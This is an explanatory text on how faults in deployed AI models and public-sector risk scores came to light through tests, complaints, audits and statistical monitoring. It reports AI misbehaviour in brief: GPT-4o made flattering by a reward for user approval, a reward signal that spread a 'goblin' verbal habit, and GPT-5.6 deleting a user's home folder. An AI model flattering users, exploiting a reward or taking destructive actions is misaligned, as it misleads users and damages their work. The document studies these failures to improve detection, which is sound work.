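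Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests, asked staff to make spot checks, and released changes to small groups first. A rough calculation shows why a benchmark could miss the routing error. Suppose Claude normally solves 80 percent of 500 tasks. If 0.8 percent of requests went to the wrong servers and every one of those answers failed, the score would fall by about 0.6 points. Chance alone can easily move such a score by 1 or 2 points. The actual fall would be smaller still because, as Anthropic points out, Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A benchmark also has to run on the same servers as users' requests to reveal a routing error. Anthropic now plans to run tests continuously on its live systems.

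Privacy rules also slowed the search. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't reported as feedback. The engineers knew that complaints were increasing but often could not read the answers in question, which they needed to reproduce the bugs. Even when negative reports jumped on 29 August, they did not immediately connect the jump with that day's change to the servers, because the change seemed routine. They corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the error began, although some cloud platforms received the fix later.

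### Three changes to a coding agent

Half a year later, Anthropic had similar trouble with Claude Code. Several changes again overlapped and affected different users at different times, so the result looked like a general decline. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again gives three causes.

On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default level of reasoning effort from high to medium because long pauses sometimes made the program look frozen. Its tests had correctly predicted slightly worse results, but they could not predict how much users would mind. Users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, yet most kept the medium setting even after Anthropic made it easier to change. Anyone judging by their settings would have thought they were content. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

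On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a bug in Claude Code, which normally keeps a record of the model's reasoning so that the model can see why it made earlier edits. To make sessions cheaper to resume, Anthropic wanted the program to delete older reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, the program deleted it at every later step and kept only the most recent piece. For example, if a programmer returned after more than an hour and asked the agent to finish renaming a function in ten files, by the sixth file the agent could still see which files it had edited, but not why it had decided to skip two of them.

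This code passed several reviews by people and automated tools, as well as unit tests of single functions and end-to-end tests of the whole program. Anthropic's staff also used it in their own work. But the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Staff needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they released a fix on 10 April, 15 days after releasing the bug.

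The bug also made the servers do extra processing, which is easier to measure than the quality of answers. After each deletion, they had to reprocess text that they could otherwise have reused. Anthropic thinks this explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast. An engineer might have found the bug without judging any answers, by comparing how much processing sessions needed before and after a long break.

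During the investigation, Anthropic ran its AI code reviewer on the faulty changes again. With access to all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but it involves only one bug, and Anthropic already knew which changes to examine. The company does not report how many other comments the reviewer made or how often it objects to correct changes. The test does show that the code contained enough information for a reviewer to find the fault. But the reviewer had to look beyond the changed lines, which Yang, He and colleagues also found to be difficult for AI reviewers. Anthropic is now giving its reviewer access to more of the surrounding code.

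In the last of the three changes, on 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude's system prompt to use no more than 25 words between steps and no more than 100 in most final answers. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt to see what each one did, and one evaluation showed a 3 percent drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

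A drop of this size takes a lot of testing to find. Anthropic does not give the scores, but if the share of solved tasks fell from 80 to 77 percent, detecting the drop would take about 1,140 tasks by the formula from the benefits office, even if the old score was known exactly. When there are many evaluations, one may fall by chance, but the same one fell for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance less likely. Removing two sentences from a prompt also does little harm if the drop turns out to be due to chance.

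### A habit that showed only in counts

OpenAI's other case did little harm, but it is the clearest example of an error that nobody could recognise from a single output. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check for particular verbal habits. A safety researcher had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of the model's metaphors and asked colleagues to include them in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the release, and that of "gremlin" by 52 percent.

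A single mention of a goblin in an answer is harmless and may even be charming. Suppose goblins used to appear in 1 answer in 10,000 and now appear in 2.75 in 10,000. Someone who reads 20 answers a day will see a goblin about every 182 days instead of every 500, and is unlikely to suspect a trend. In a million answers, the count rises from 100 to 275, an increase far too large to be chance. But an analyst has no reason to count goblins until somebody mentions them. The researcher's few odd cases gave analysts a reason to count, just as a patient's remark about the smaller hospital could show the analyst there where to look.

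The increase did not worry OpenAI much at first. A few months later, after the release of GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed many more mentions of creatures, and the company looked for the cause. It found the first clue when it split the count by personality, a setting that let users choose ChatGPT's style. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of all answers but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT.

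The instructions for this personality asked for playful language, which explained some of the mentions of goblins but not why they were becoming more frequent. OpenAI then compared answers that the model had written to the same tasks during training. One reward signal, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out because in 76.2 percent of the datasets it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

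Goblins also became more common in answers without the Nerdy instructions, although only Nerdy answers earned the reward. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. All the personalities use the same underlying model, so a habit that it learns in one setting can appear in another. The habit could also reach later models, because OpenAI reused some of its models' answers as training examples. When OpenAI searched the examples for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and unusually many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The hypothetical hospital created a similar loop when it retrained its model on records that the nurse's calls had changed.

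OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first count. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause. As soon as staff tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they noticed how often it mentioned goblins, and the company had to add an instruction to suppress the mentions.

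### The four cases compared

| Case | Cause | Checks that missed it | First sign | Time to a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o, 2025 | Several training changes, including a reward for user approval | Test questions, safety tests, A/B test | Some expert testers felt uneasy before release | About 5 days |
| Claude server bugs, 2025 | Misrouting, a misconfiguration and a compiler bug | Benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks, release to small groups | Users complained in early August | 8 to 30 days, longer on some platforms |
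| Claude Code, 2026 | Lower default effort, a bug that deleted reasoning, and a limit on length | Code review, unit and end-to-end tests, internal use, weeks of evaluation | Users complained from early March | 4 to 34 days |
| Goblins, 2025–2026 | A reward signal for one personality | Evaluations and training metrics | Users found the model overfamiliar, and a researcher asked for a count | About 4 months, longer for GPT-5.5 |

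The times are not a fair measure of how alert each company was. GPT-4o changed for everyone within two days, so people who disliked the change could all blame the same recent update, whereas the misrouting at first affected less than one request in a hundred. Anthropic withdrew the length limit after four days partly because it was already investigating the other complaints about Claude Code.

### Complaints as an alarm

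Companies seem to depend on people's reports more for generative AI than for other online services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. Customers or engineers reported 38.3 percent of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7 percent in other cloud services, and automatic monitors detected the rest. Part of the difference may be due to the immaturity of the AI services, since nearly half were still in development or preview and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. But it was often users who reported invalid output, which monitors that check for failed requests and delays can miss.

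In the AI services, 6.6 percent of the incidents that people reported were false alarms, compared with 11.0 percent of those that monitors reported. The study counts only complaints that someone recorded as an incident, and most complaints are never recorded, so the lower rate does not show that people are better detectors.

In both of Anthropic's cases, complaints began at about the same time as the faults, but the company could not at first tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Suppose a company handles a million conversations a day and gets 1,000 complaints, a number that regularly swings by 200 with outages, news stories and the day of the week. If a new fault spoils 0.8 percent of conversations and 2 percent of the people affected complain, the fault adds 160 complaints a day, which is within the usual swing. If it spreads to 16 percent of conversations, it adds 3,200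 a day, which the company would almost certainly notice.

The company could find the fault much sooner if each complaint came with the name of the server that produced the answer. In this example, the faulty servers would account for 168 complaints a day instead of the usual 8.

OpenAI did something similar in October 2025, when complaints about Codex were increasing even though staff had noticed nothing in their own work and the main product figures looked normal. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware involved. The team was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day, and a small group spent a week only testing possible explanations.

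The Codex team found several smaller problems rather than one large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and Codex became less accurate when it had to summarise a long conversation several times. A bug that made it switch languages mid-answer affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. The team also noticed that people were connecting Codex to more and more outside tools, so some of the apparent decline may have come from changes in how they used it. A rise in complaints is therefore a reason to investigate, but developers can't tell from it how many faults there are, or whether the system has changed at all.

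Complaints are much more useful when they include hard evidence. In August 2026, some ChatGPT users suspected that they were getting a weaker model than the one they had selected. In *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one of them posted the technical record of a request, which listed GPT-5.6 as the model requested and GPT-5.5-mini as the model that answered. Another user's post, *August 26 Update*, relays OpenAI's acknowledgement that about 3 percent of Pro and Thinking turns had gone to the smaller model by mistake. Even such a record can be ambiguous, because OpenAI sometimes limits access to its models on purpose. Its staff explained in the thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026) that it may do this temporarily because of activity on a user's account.

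If the damage is obvious, very few complaints are enough to reveal a fault, because people rarely put such damage down to chance. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated what one of its managers, Thibault Sottiaux, called "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. According to the explanation quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), the model had tried to set up a temporary folder and had mistakenly deleted the user's home folder.

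Users can also correctly notice a decline but misidentify its cause. While Claude Code was getting worse, Stella Laurenzo published an analysis of 6,852 session files. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, the analysis showed Claude doing less research before editing code. A copy that benvanik (2026) posted as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* links the decline to a February update that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, writing as bcherny, replied that the update had changed only what users saw, not how the model reasoned.

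InfoQ notes that the symptoms closely match the causes that Anthropic later found, and Willison concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems". The dates fit less well, because the analysis describes a decline that began in February and Anthropic's earliest change was on 4 March. The February decline may have been an illusion, since most of the detailed January logs needed as a baseline were lost. If it was real, it may have had a different cause, such as the new model that Anthropic released in Claude Code in February.

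Some faults give users no reason to complain. In November 2026, OpenAI admitted that it had metered GPT-6.2 usage incorrectly. Barlow (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* that customers could reach their limits up to 40 percent faster once the company had corrected the mistake. The error had made their subscriptions last longer, which few people would report. Flattery is a similar problem, because the people it affects may enjoy it.

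### Faults that the reports leave out

OpenAI's engineers investigated Codex in October 2025 but missed a fault that had been present since the first of that month. John Zachary Fitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, explains that a new security measure deleted certain settings before the main program started. Some users' software needed these settings to find fast maths libraries or to use a graphics chip. Without them, the software used slower methods and gave no error message. In one of Fitch's tests, a calculation took 2.7 seconds instead of 0.24.

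Fitch, a user, reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI fixed it the next day, 100 days after the faulty release. The October report had mentioned that Codex was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits, and attributed this to the model's persistence. Slow libraries might explain some of those retries, but neither account establishes this. Nobody reading the October report when it came out could have known that the fault existed.

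We therefore can't work out from incident reports what share of faults people detect. Four reported faults would be 40 percent of the total if ten had reached users, but only 4 percent if a hundred had, and the reports would be the same in both cases. The reports also leave out most of the faults that tests caught before release, so they don't show that testing usually fails. The reported repair times are probably too short to be typical, because they exclude faults that are still running.

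Companies also choose which faults to write about and how to describe them. Anthropic says it does not usually publish so much technical detail. Outsiders can check only parts of these accounts, and they sometimes disagree with them. InfoQ mentions a user who found the length limits still in Claude Code's system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal.

The faults in these reports were probably easier to notice than most. Many of the people affected were programmers who used the systems every day, could compare the results with the previous week's, and discussed them online. Users can't make that comparison if a fault has existed since the first day. And a villager whom the hospital never phones doesn't know that a model ranked her too low, so she can't report the error.

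## Audits of decision systems in hospitals and government

Finding people whom a risk score wrongly passed over usually requires records on everyone the system scored. Researchers have used such records to check systems already in use by doctors, nurses and child-welfare staff, while a tribunal and a court exposed a faulty benefits system case by case. These examples cover months or years of real work, which no laboratory experiment can.

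### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many health systems in the United States run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. It cites industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people in the US each year.

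The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and past costs but not race, to predict each patient's costs in the following year. The hospital in the study treated this prediction as a measure of need. It automatically put forward patients at or above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who received some information about each patient and considered whether the programme would help.

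Cost and need are closely related, but not in the same way for everyone. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Suppose two patients are equally ill with diabetes and kidney disease. One sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year, while the other can't easily get time off work, misses appointments and costs $10,200. An algorithm that ranks patients by predicted cost will rank the second patient lower, even if it predicts both costs perfectly.

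The researchers needed a measure of health that did not depend on spending, so they linked the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients to diagnoses and laboratory results, then compared patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at any given score. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers compared costs, which the algorithm was built to predict, so anyone who tested it only on costs would have found it fair. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

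In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The share of Black patients in the automatic group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The researchers also trained new models in the same way on different targets. The highest-risk group was 14.1 percent Black when the model predicted cost and 26.7 percent Black when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. Each model also predicted the other's target reasonably well, so comparing their overall accuracy would have given little sign of this difference.

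No single score looked wrong to a doctor, because a score at the 97th percentile seemed right for a Black patient with five chronic illnesses. The fault appeared only when Black patients were compared with White patients who had the same score and were somewhat less ill. If the number of illnesses among such patients has a standard deviation of 2.5 (an assumed figure), detecting a difference of one illness takes about 77 patients from each group, by the same standards as in the benefits office. A doctor with 2,000 patients would have about 60 in the top 3 percent, and perhaps 11 of them would be Black.

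The doctors' decisions barely changed the outcome. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and selecting those with the most predicted illnesses would have given 26.9 percent. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but chance could easily produce the 0.9-point difference from random selection (p = 0.83). Administrative rules also affected who could join, so the doctors were not solely responsible, but most of the bias remained even though they had outside knowledge of how ill each patient was.

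Outside experts could miss the fault too. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. An audit that uses the developer's definition of the right answer will not detect a mistake in that definition.

### A sepsis alarm that missed two-thirds of cases

Sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to infection, can kill quickly, so hospitals want to treat it early. In 2018, Epic, a company whose software holds patient records at many US hospitals, released a model that regularly recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff when it is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

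Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18 percent of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67 percent). It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group it was most likely to help.

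The two results differ mainly because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official ones and excluded alerts that came after clinicians had acted. Singh argued that Epic's definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, though he did not accuse the company of a mistake in its analysis.

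The timing matters because the model's inputs included antibiotics. If a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics, the patient's score may jump at 10:15. The score is correct, but the doctor already suspected sepsis. The `ward_2` column in the hypothetical hospital had a similar flaw, since it helped the model only after the event the model was supposed to predict.

A later study at the same hospital measured how much this mattered, using the scores of 77,000 adult patients. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model ranked patients correctly 87 percent of the time when researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62 percent when they counted only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 percent when they counted only those from before anyone had ordered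 a blood culture.

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts because nurses had reported getting too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later confirmed the increase in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. Between three weeks before and three weeks after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, the share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9 to 21 percent. The total number of alerts rose by 43 percent, even though the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients.

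The nurses correctly and quickly noticed that the alarm was going off more often, but anyone on a ward can notice that without knowing which alerts are correct. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and part of the increase was to be expected, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. The finding that the model missed 67 percent of sepsis cases came from 2018 and 2019 data, before the pandemic. A nurse whose patient developed sepsis without an alert would know that the alarm had failed once, but she would have needed a list of all the hospital's sepsis cases to learn that it missed two out of three.

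Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, at least roughly as good as Epic's own figures, and it outperformed the old version at every site. But with the alert threshold set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold needed to do this ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could catch a very different share of cases.

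Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, show that a model's measured accuracy also depends heavily on what researchers count. They tested the new version, without local adjustment, at three hospitals near Boston. When they judged each hospital stay by its highest relevant score, the AUC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one, when they judged the scores hour by hour. The hourly figures are probably closer to a nurse's experience, and at that rate a nurse who assumed every alert was false would be right 24 times out of 25.

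| Version | Who measured it | Where | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Epic | Not given | 0.76–0.83 |
| 1 | Wong, Otles and colleagues | One health system | 0.63 |
| 1 | Wong, Currey and colleagues | Four health systems | 0.65–0.84 |
| 2 | Epic | Three sites | 0.83–0.86 |
| 2 | Wong, Currey and colleagues | Four health systems | 0.82–0.92 |
| 2 | Tuttle and colleagues | Three hospitals | 0.86 by stay, 0.62 by hour |

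The third row shows that the old version could do well in some places, at least under the newer definition of sepsis. A good result at one hospital is therefore weak evidence of how the model will do at another. A model can also stay in use after bad results are published. Wong, Currey and colleagues report figures from Epic showing that 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one.

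### Call workers who overrode wrong scores

The best evidence in favour of human oversight comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report, based on government records about the children and adults involved. If a child's predicted risk of removal from the home was 18 or higher, the screen labelled the investigation "mandatory", and a worker who wanted to close the case needed a supervisor's approval.

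Some of the scores were wrong because the county's software, which looked up each family's history at the time of the call, sometimes returned a zero where the records contained a different value. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Most were the same or nearly the same, but some differed by more than 12 points. This fault created a rare natural experiment, because no ethics board would let researchers deliberately show workers wrong scores in real child-abuse cases.

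The call workers did not simply follow the score on the screen. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30 percent of the rest. The social workers who then visited the families decided to open a case more than half the time in the first group and 15 percent of the time in the second. This suggests that the call workers had picked out families who needed help.

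Workers did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all cases labelled "mandatory" and 57 percent of those labelled that way by mistake. They were therefore less likely to investigate when the label was wrong, but most of the wrongly labelled families still faced an investigation. At lower scores, workers showed little sign of recognising when a score was too high. They may have been reluctant to close a case that might end in harm to a child, which would be sensible if they considered a missed case much worse than an unnecessary visit.

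The workers had much more information than the score. They had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct history. They had also all learned to judge cases before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. Bainbridge had earlier raised the same concern about operators who have never run the plant by hand.

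It is much less clear that anyone on the hotline noticed the fault itself. The paper reports only that the fault was discovered some time after the tool was introduced, not who discovered it. For example, a worker who saw a score of 9 for a family with four earlier reports of neglect could open the records, find the four reports and decide to investigate. But the screen did not show the model's inputs, so she could not know that the model had received a zero instead of a four. She might well conclude that it gave little weight to earlier reports. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that workers might have discovered the fault if the screen had displayed the inputs, but warn that workers might then have relied on the display and stopped opening the records.

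An analyst could have found the fault without judging any families, by comparing how often each input was zero in the live system with how often it was zero in the county's records. The workers limited the damage, but the system kept producing wrong scores until somebody traced the cause.

The study could make the workers look better than they were, because the researchers recalculated the scores from later records. Records change as a case develops, for example when staff identify a different adult as the perpetrator. A worker's decision to investigate may have raised some recalculated scores, if the investigation added damaging information. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores less than the software fault did.

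The other problem is that two of the results are slightly at odds. For cases that should have had the "mandatory" label, the investigation rate was about the same whatever score the workers saw. But the rate for such cases had risen from 58 to 71 percent when workers began using the tool. If wrong low scores didn't reduce the rate, it is hard to see why correct high scores would have raised it so much. Badly wrong scores were uncommon, so chance may partly explain the discrepancy.

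Despite these doubts, the call workers seem to have corrected more than the doctors in Obermeyer and colleagues' study did. The kind of error probably explains much of the difference. A score that is 12 points too low contradicts the family's records, and a careful person can notice that in a single case. A doctor would see no such conflict between a high score and one additional chronic illness.

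### Debts that a tribunal had already rejected

In 2015, Australia's government began automatically checking past welfare payments and demanding money back from people who seemed to have been overpaid. The scheme, which Australians came to call Robodebt, used a simple calculation instead of a trained model. It correctly calculated the wrong quantity, which is the same kind of error as predicting cost in place of need.

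The scheme used income averaging. A person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but tax records gave their income for the whole year, so the scheme spread that income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman had no work for the first 13 fortnights and correctly claimed benefits, then earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year. Her income for the year would be A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight she claimed benefits, so she would appear to owe money. The method gave the right answer for people with a steady wage, so a test on them would have found nothing wrong.

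People who received debt demands could appeal, and some appeals reached the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which independently reviews government decisions. In 2017, the tribunal found that such debts could not be legally enforced. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at the responsible department, admitted to a later inquiry that she had never read this finding.

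The tribunal reached similar conclusions in other cases. According to The Canberra Times, the inquiry found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and kept averaging incomes. The cases stayed private because the department did not challenge the decisions at a higher level of the tribunal, where they would have become public. Each successful appeal corrected one debt, and people with identical debts had no way of hearing about it.

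The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019, more than four years after it began and more than two years after the tribunal's finding. The scheme ended in 2020. The Australian Government's statement on the inquiry, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. It adds that ministers dismissed or ignored repeated concerns from public servants, victims, community organisations and legal experts. A government of the opposing party wrote this statement, so it is hardly neutral. But the published record of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also lists several safeguards that did not or could not stop the scheme, including government lawyers, the tribunal and the ombudsman.

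Some people inside the system noticed the fault but lacked the power to stop it, and a higher catch rate would not have given them that power. Dealing with the consequences took even longer. Canberra Daily reports that a sealed chapter of the inquiry's report, which recommended investigations of politicians and senior officials, became public nearly two and a half years later, once those investigations were over.

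Appeals also reveal faults only in the cases of people who appeal. Michigan's MiDAS system, which judged unemployment claims automatically, is a rare case in which faults in unappealed decisions were counted. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state later reviewed more than 62,000 fraud penalties that nobody had appealed, and according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017), it reversed about 44,000 of them, or roughly 70 percent. The absence of an appeal was therefore poor evidence that a decision was correct. Michigan has since started using AI to process food-aid applications, and Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) describes worries that the problems with MiDAS could recur.

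### What device recalls add

Case studies can't show how common such faults are, but for medical devices there is at least an official list of recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the agency's recall database. Sixty of the devices (6.3 percent) had been recalled, a total of 182 times, and 109 of those recalls concerned diagnostic or measurement errors. Companies had begun 43 percent of the recalls within a year of clearance, about twice the share reported for all devices that reach the market by the same route. Nearly all AI devices take this route, which does not require companies to test a device on patients first.

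Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted somewhat differently and found 43 recalled devices among 903 (4.8 percent), half of them recalled within 458 days. Both studies link recalls to missing clinical evidence, but the link is stronger in the study by Lee and colleagues, who found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Ren, Fraser and Caiani estimate a 39 percent higher hazard for devices without information on clinical studies, with an interval from 16 percent lower to about 250 percent higher. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the figures of Lee and colleagues.

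Neither count is a fault rate, because some recalls concern physical hazards unrelated to AI, and Lee and colleagues left out software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls. Recalls also happen only after somebody notices a problem, so the counts, like companies' incident reports, overrepresent faults that are easy to find. A device that is slightly less accurate for one group of patients could stay on the market for years without entering the database.

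### Who found the faults

| Case | Who established the fault | What they had | What front-line staff had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-based health score | Researchers | Scores, costs and health records for about 50,000 patients | One patient's score and medical information |
| Epic's sepsis model, version 1 | Researchers at a hospital that used it | A list of all sepsis cases, with the times of scores and treatments | Alerts, but no count of the cases without one |
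| Allegheny County's risk score | Not stated; researchers measured its effects | Recalculated scores to compare with those displayed | The call and the family's records, but not the model's inputs |
| Robodebt | A tribunal, then the Federal Court | Authority to rule on whether a debt was lawful | Concerns that ministers dismissed or ignored |

The researchers had information about the people a system had passed over and a definition of the right answer that did not come from the developer. They were not better than the staff at judging individual cases. A doctor could tell how ill her patient was, and a call worker had heard things that weren't in any database. Obermeyer and colleagues describe their access to an algorithm's inputs, outputs and target as rare, since companies usually keep such details secret.

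The sepsis study needed much less access. Wong, Otles and colleagues used scores and records that their own hospital already had. Their data showed about eight sepsis cases a day, so the hospital would have collected 100 in under two weeks. By the standard formula for the uncertainty of an AUC, 100 cases would have been enough to show that the model's AUC of 0.63 was well below Epic's lowest figure of 0.76. The result appeared about three years after the model's release, a delay that the number of patients can't explain. Somebody had to decide what counted as sepsis, label the cases and compare them with the scores, and none of that was part of a nurse's job.

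## What statistical monitoring after release can detect

The researchers in Michigan counted the sepsis cases the alarm had missed by comparing its scores with a list of cases once, years after its release. A hospital could instead make this comparison continuously, adding each case as soon as it learned the outcome. It would then notice a decline in the alarm's performance much sooner, provided that the outcomes arrive and aren't misleading. Much of the research on monitoring is about what to do when either condition fails.

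### Keeping a running score

One of the best tools for this is more than seventy years old. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) traces the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, to a 1954 paper by Page. Factories use it for quality control, and engineers use it to detect drift in machine learning systems. The chart keeps a single number, S, which starts at zero and changes after each decision that somebody has checked:

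S = max(0, previous S + x − k)

Here x is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, so a wrong decision adds 1 − k to S and a right one subtracts k. S never falls below zero, because a year with few errors would otherwise push it far into the negative and delay the alarm for a new fault. The chart raises an alarm when S reaches a level the office chose in advance.

The value of k depends on which change the office wants to catch. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, weights each outcome by the logarithm of how many times as likely it is at the bad rate as at the good one. If the benefits office wants to catch a rise in wrong marks from 4 to 8 percent, a wrong mark is twice as likely at the bad rate, so its weight is ln 2, or 0.693. A right mark is slightly less likely, so its weight is ln(0.92/0.96), or −0.043. The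 weights are 0.736 apart, so dividing both by 0.736 makes them 1 apart, as in the formula above, and k is 0.043/0.736, or about 0.058. S then tends to fall by 0.018 per claim at the old error rate and rise by 0.022 at the new one.

| Checked claims | Result | S afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | All right | 0 |
| 13 | Wrong | 0.94 |
| 14–23 | All right | 0.36 |
| 24 | Wrong | 1.30 |
| 25–29 | All right | 1.01 |
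| 30 | Wrong | 1.96 |
| 31–38 | All right | 1.49 |
| 39 | Wrong | 2.43 |
| 40–42 | All right | 2.26 |
| 43 | Wrong | 3.20 |

With the alarm line at 3, the office would investigate after claim 43. With the line at 5, it would keep waiting. A higher line means fewer false alarms but a longer delay, and a standard approximation gives the averages:

| Alarm line | Claims until a false alarm, if errors stay at 4% | Claims until an alarm, if errors rise to 8% |
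|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 600 | about 90 |
| 5 | about 3,400 | about 180 |
| 7 | about 16,000 | about 270 |

Raising the line by 2 delays detection by only about 90 claims but makes false alarms roughly five times rarer. If the fifty caseworkers together check 50 claims a day, a line of 5 gives a false alarm about every 70 working days and catches the doubling in about four days. A line of 7 gives a false alarm about every 320 working days and catches the doubling only two days later, so most offices would probably prefer it.

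The chart reacts much faster to large faults than to small ones. In the heart-sound experiment, S would have crossed a line of 5 during the third block of ten sounds, whatever order the errors came in. But if the error rate rises only from 4 to 5 percent, it is still below k, so S still tends to fall.

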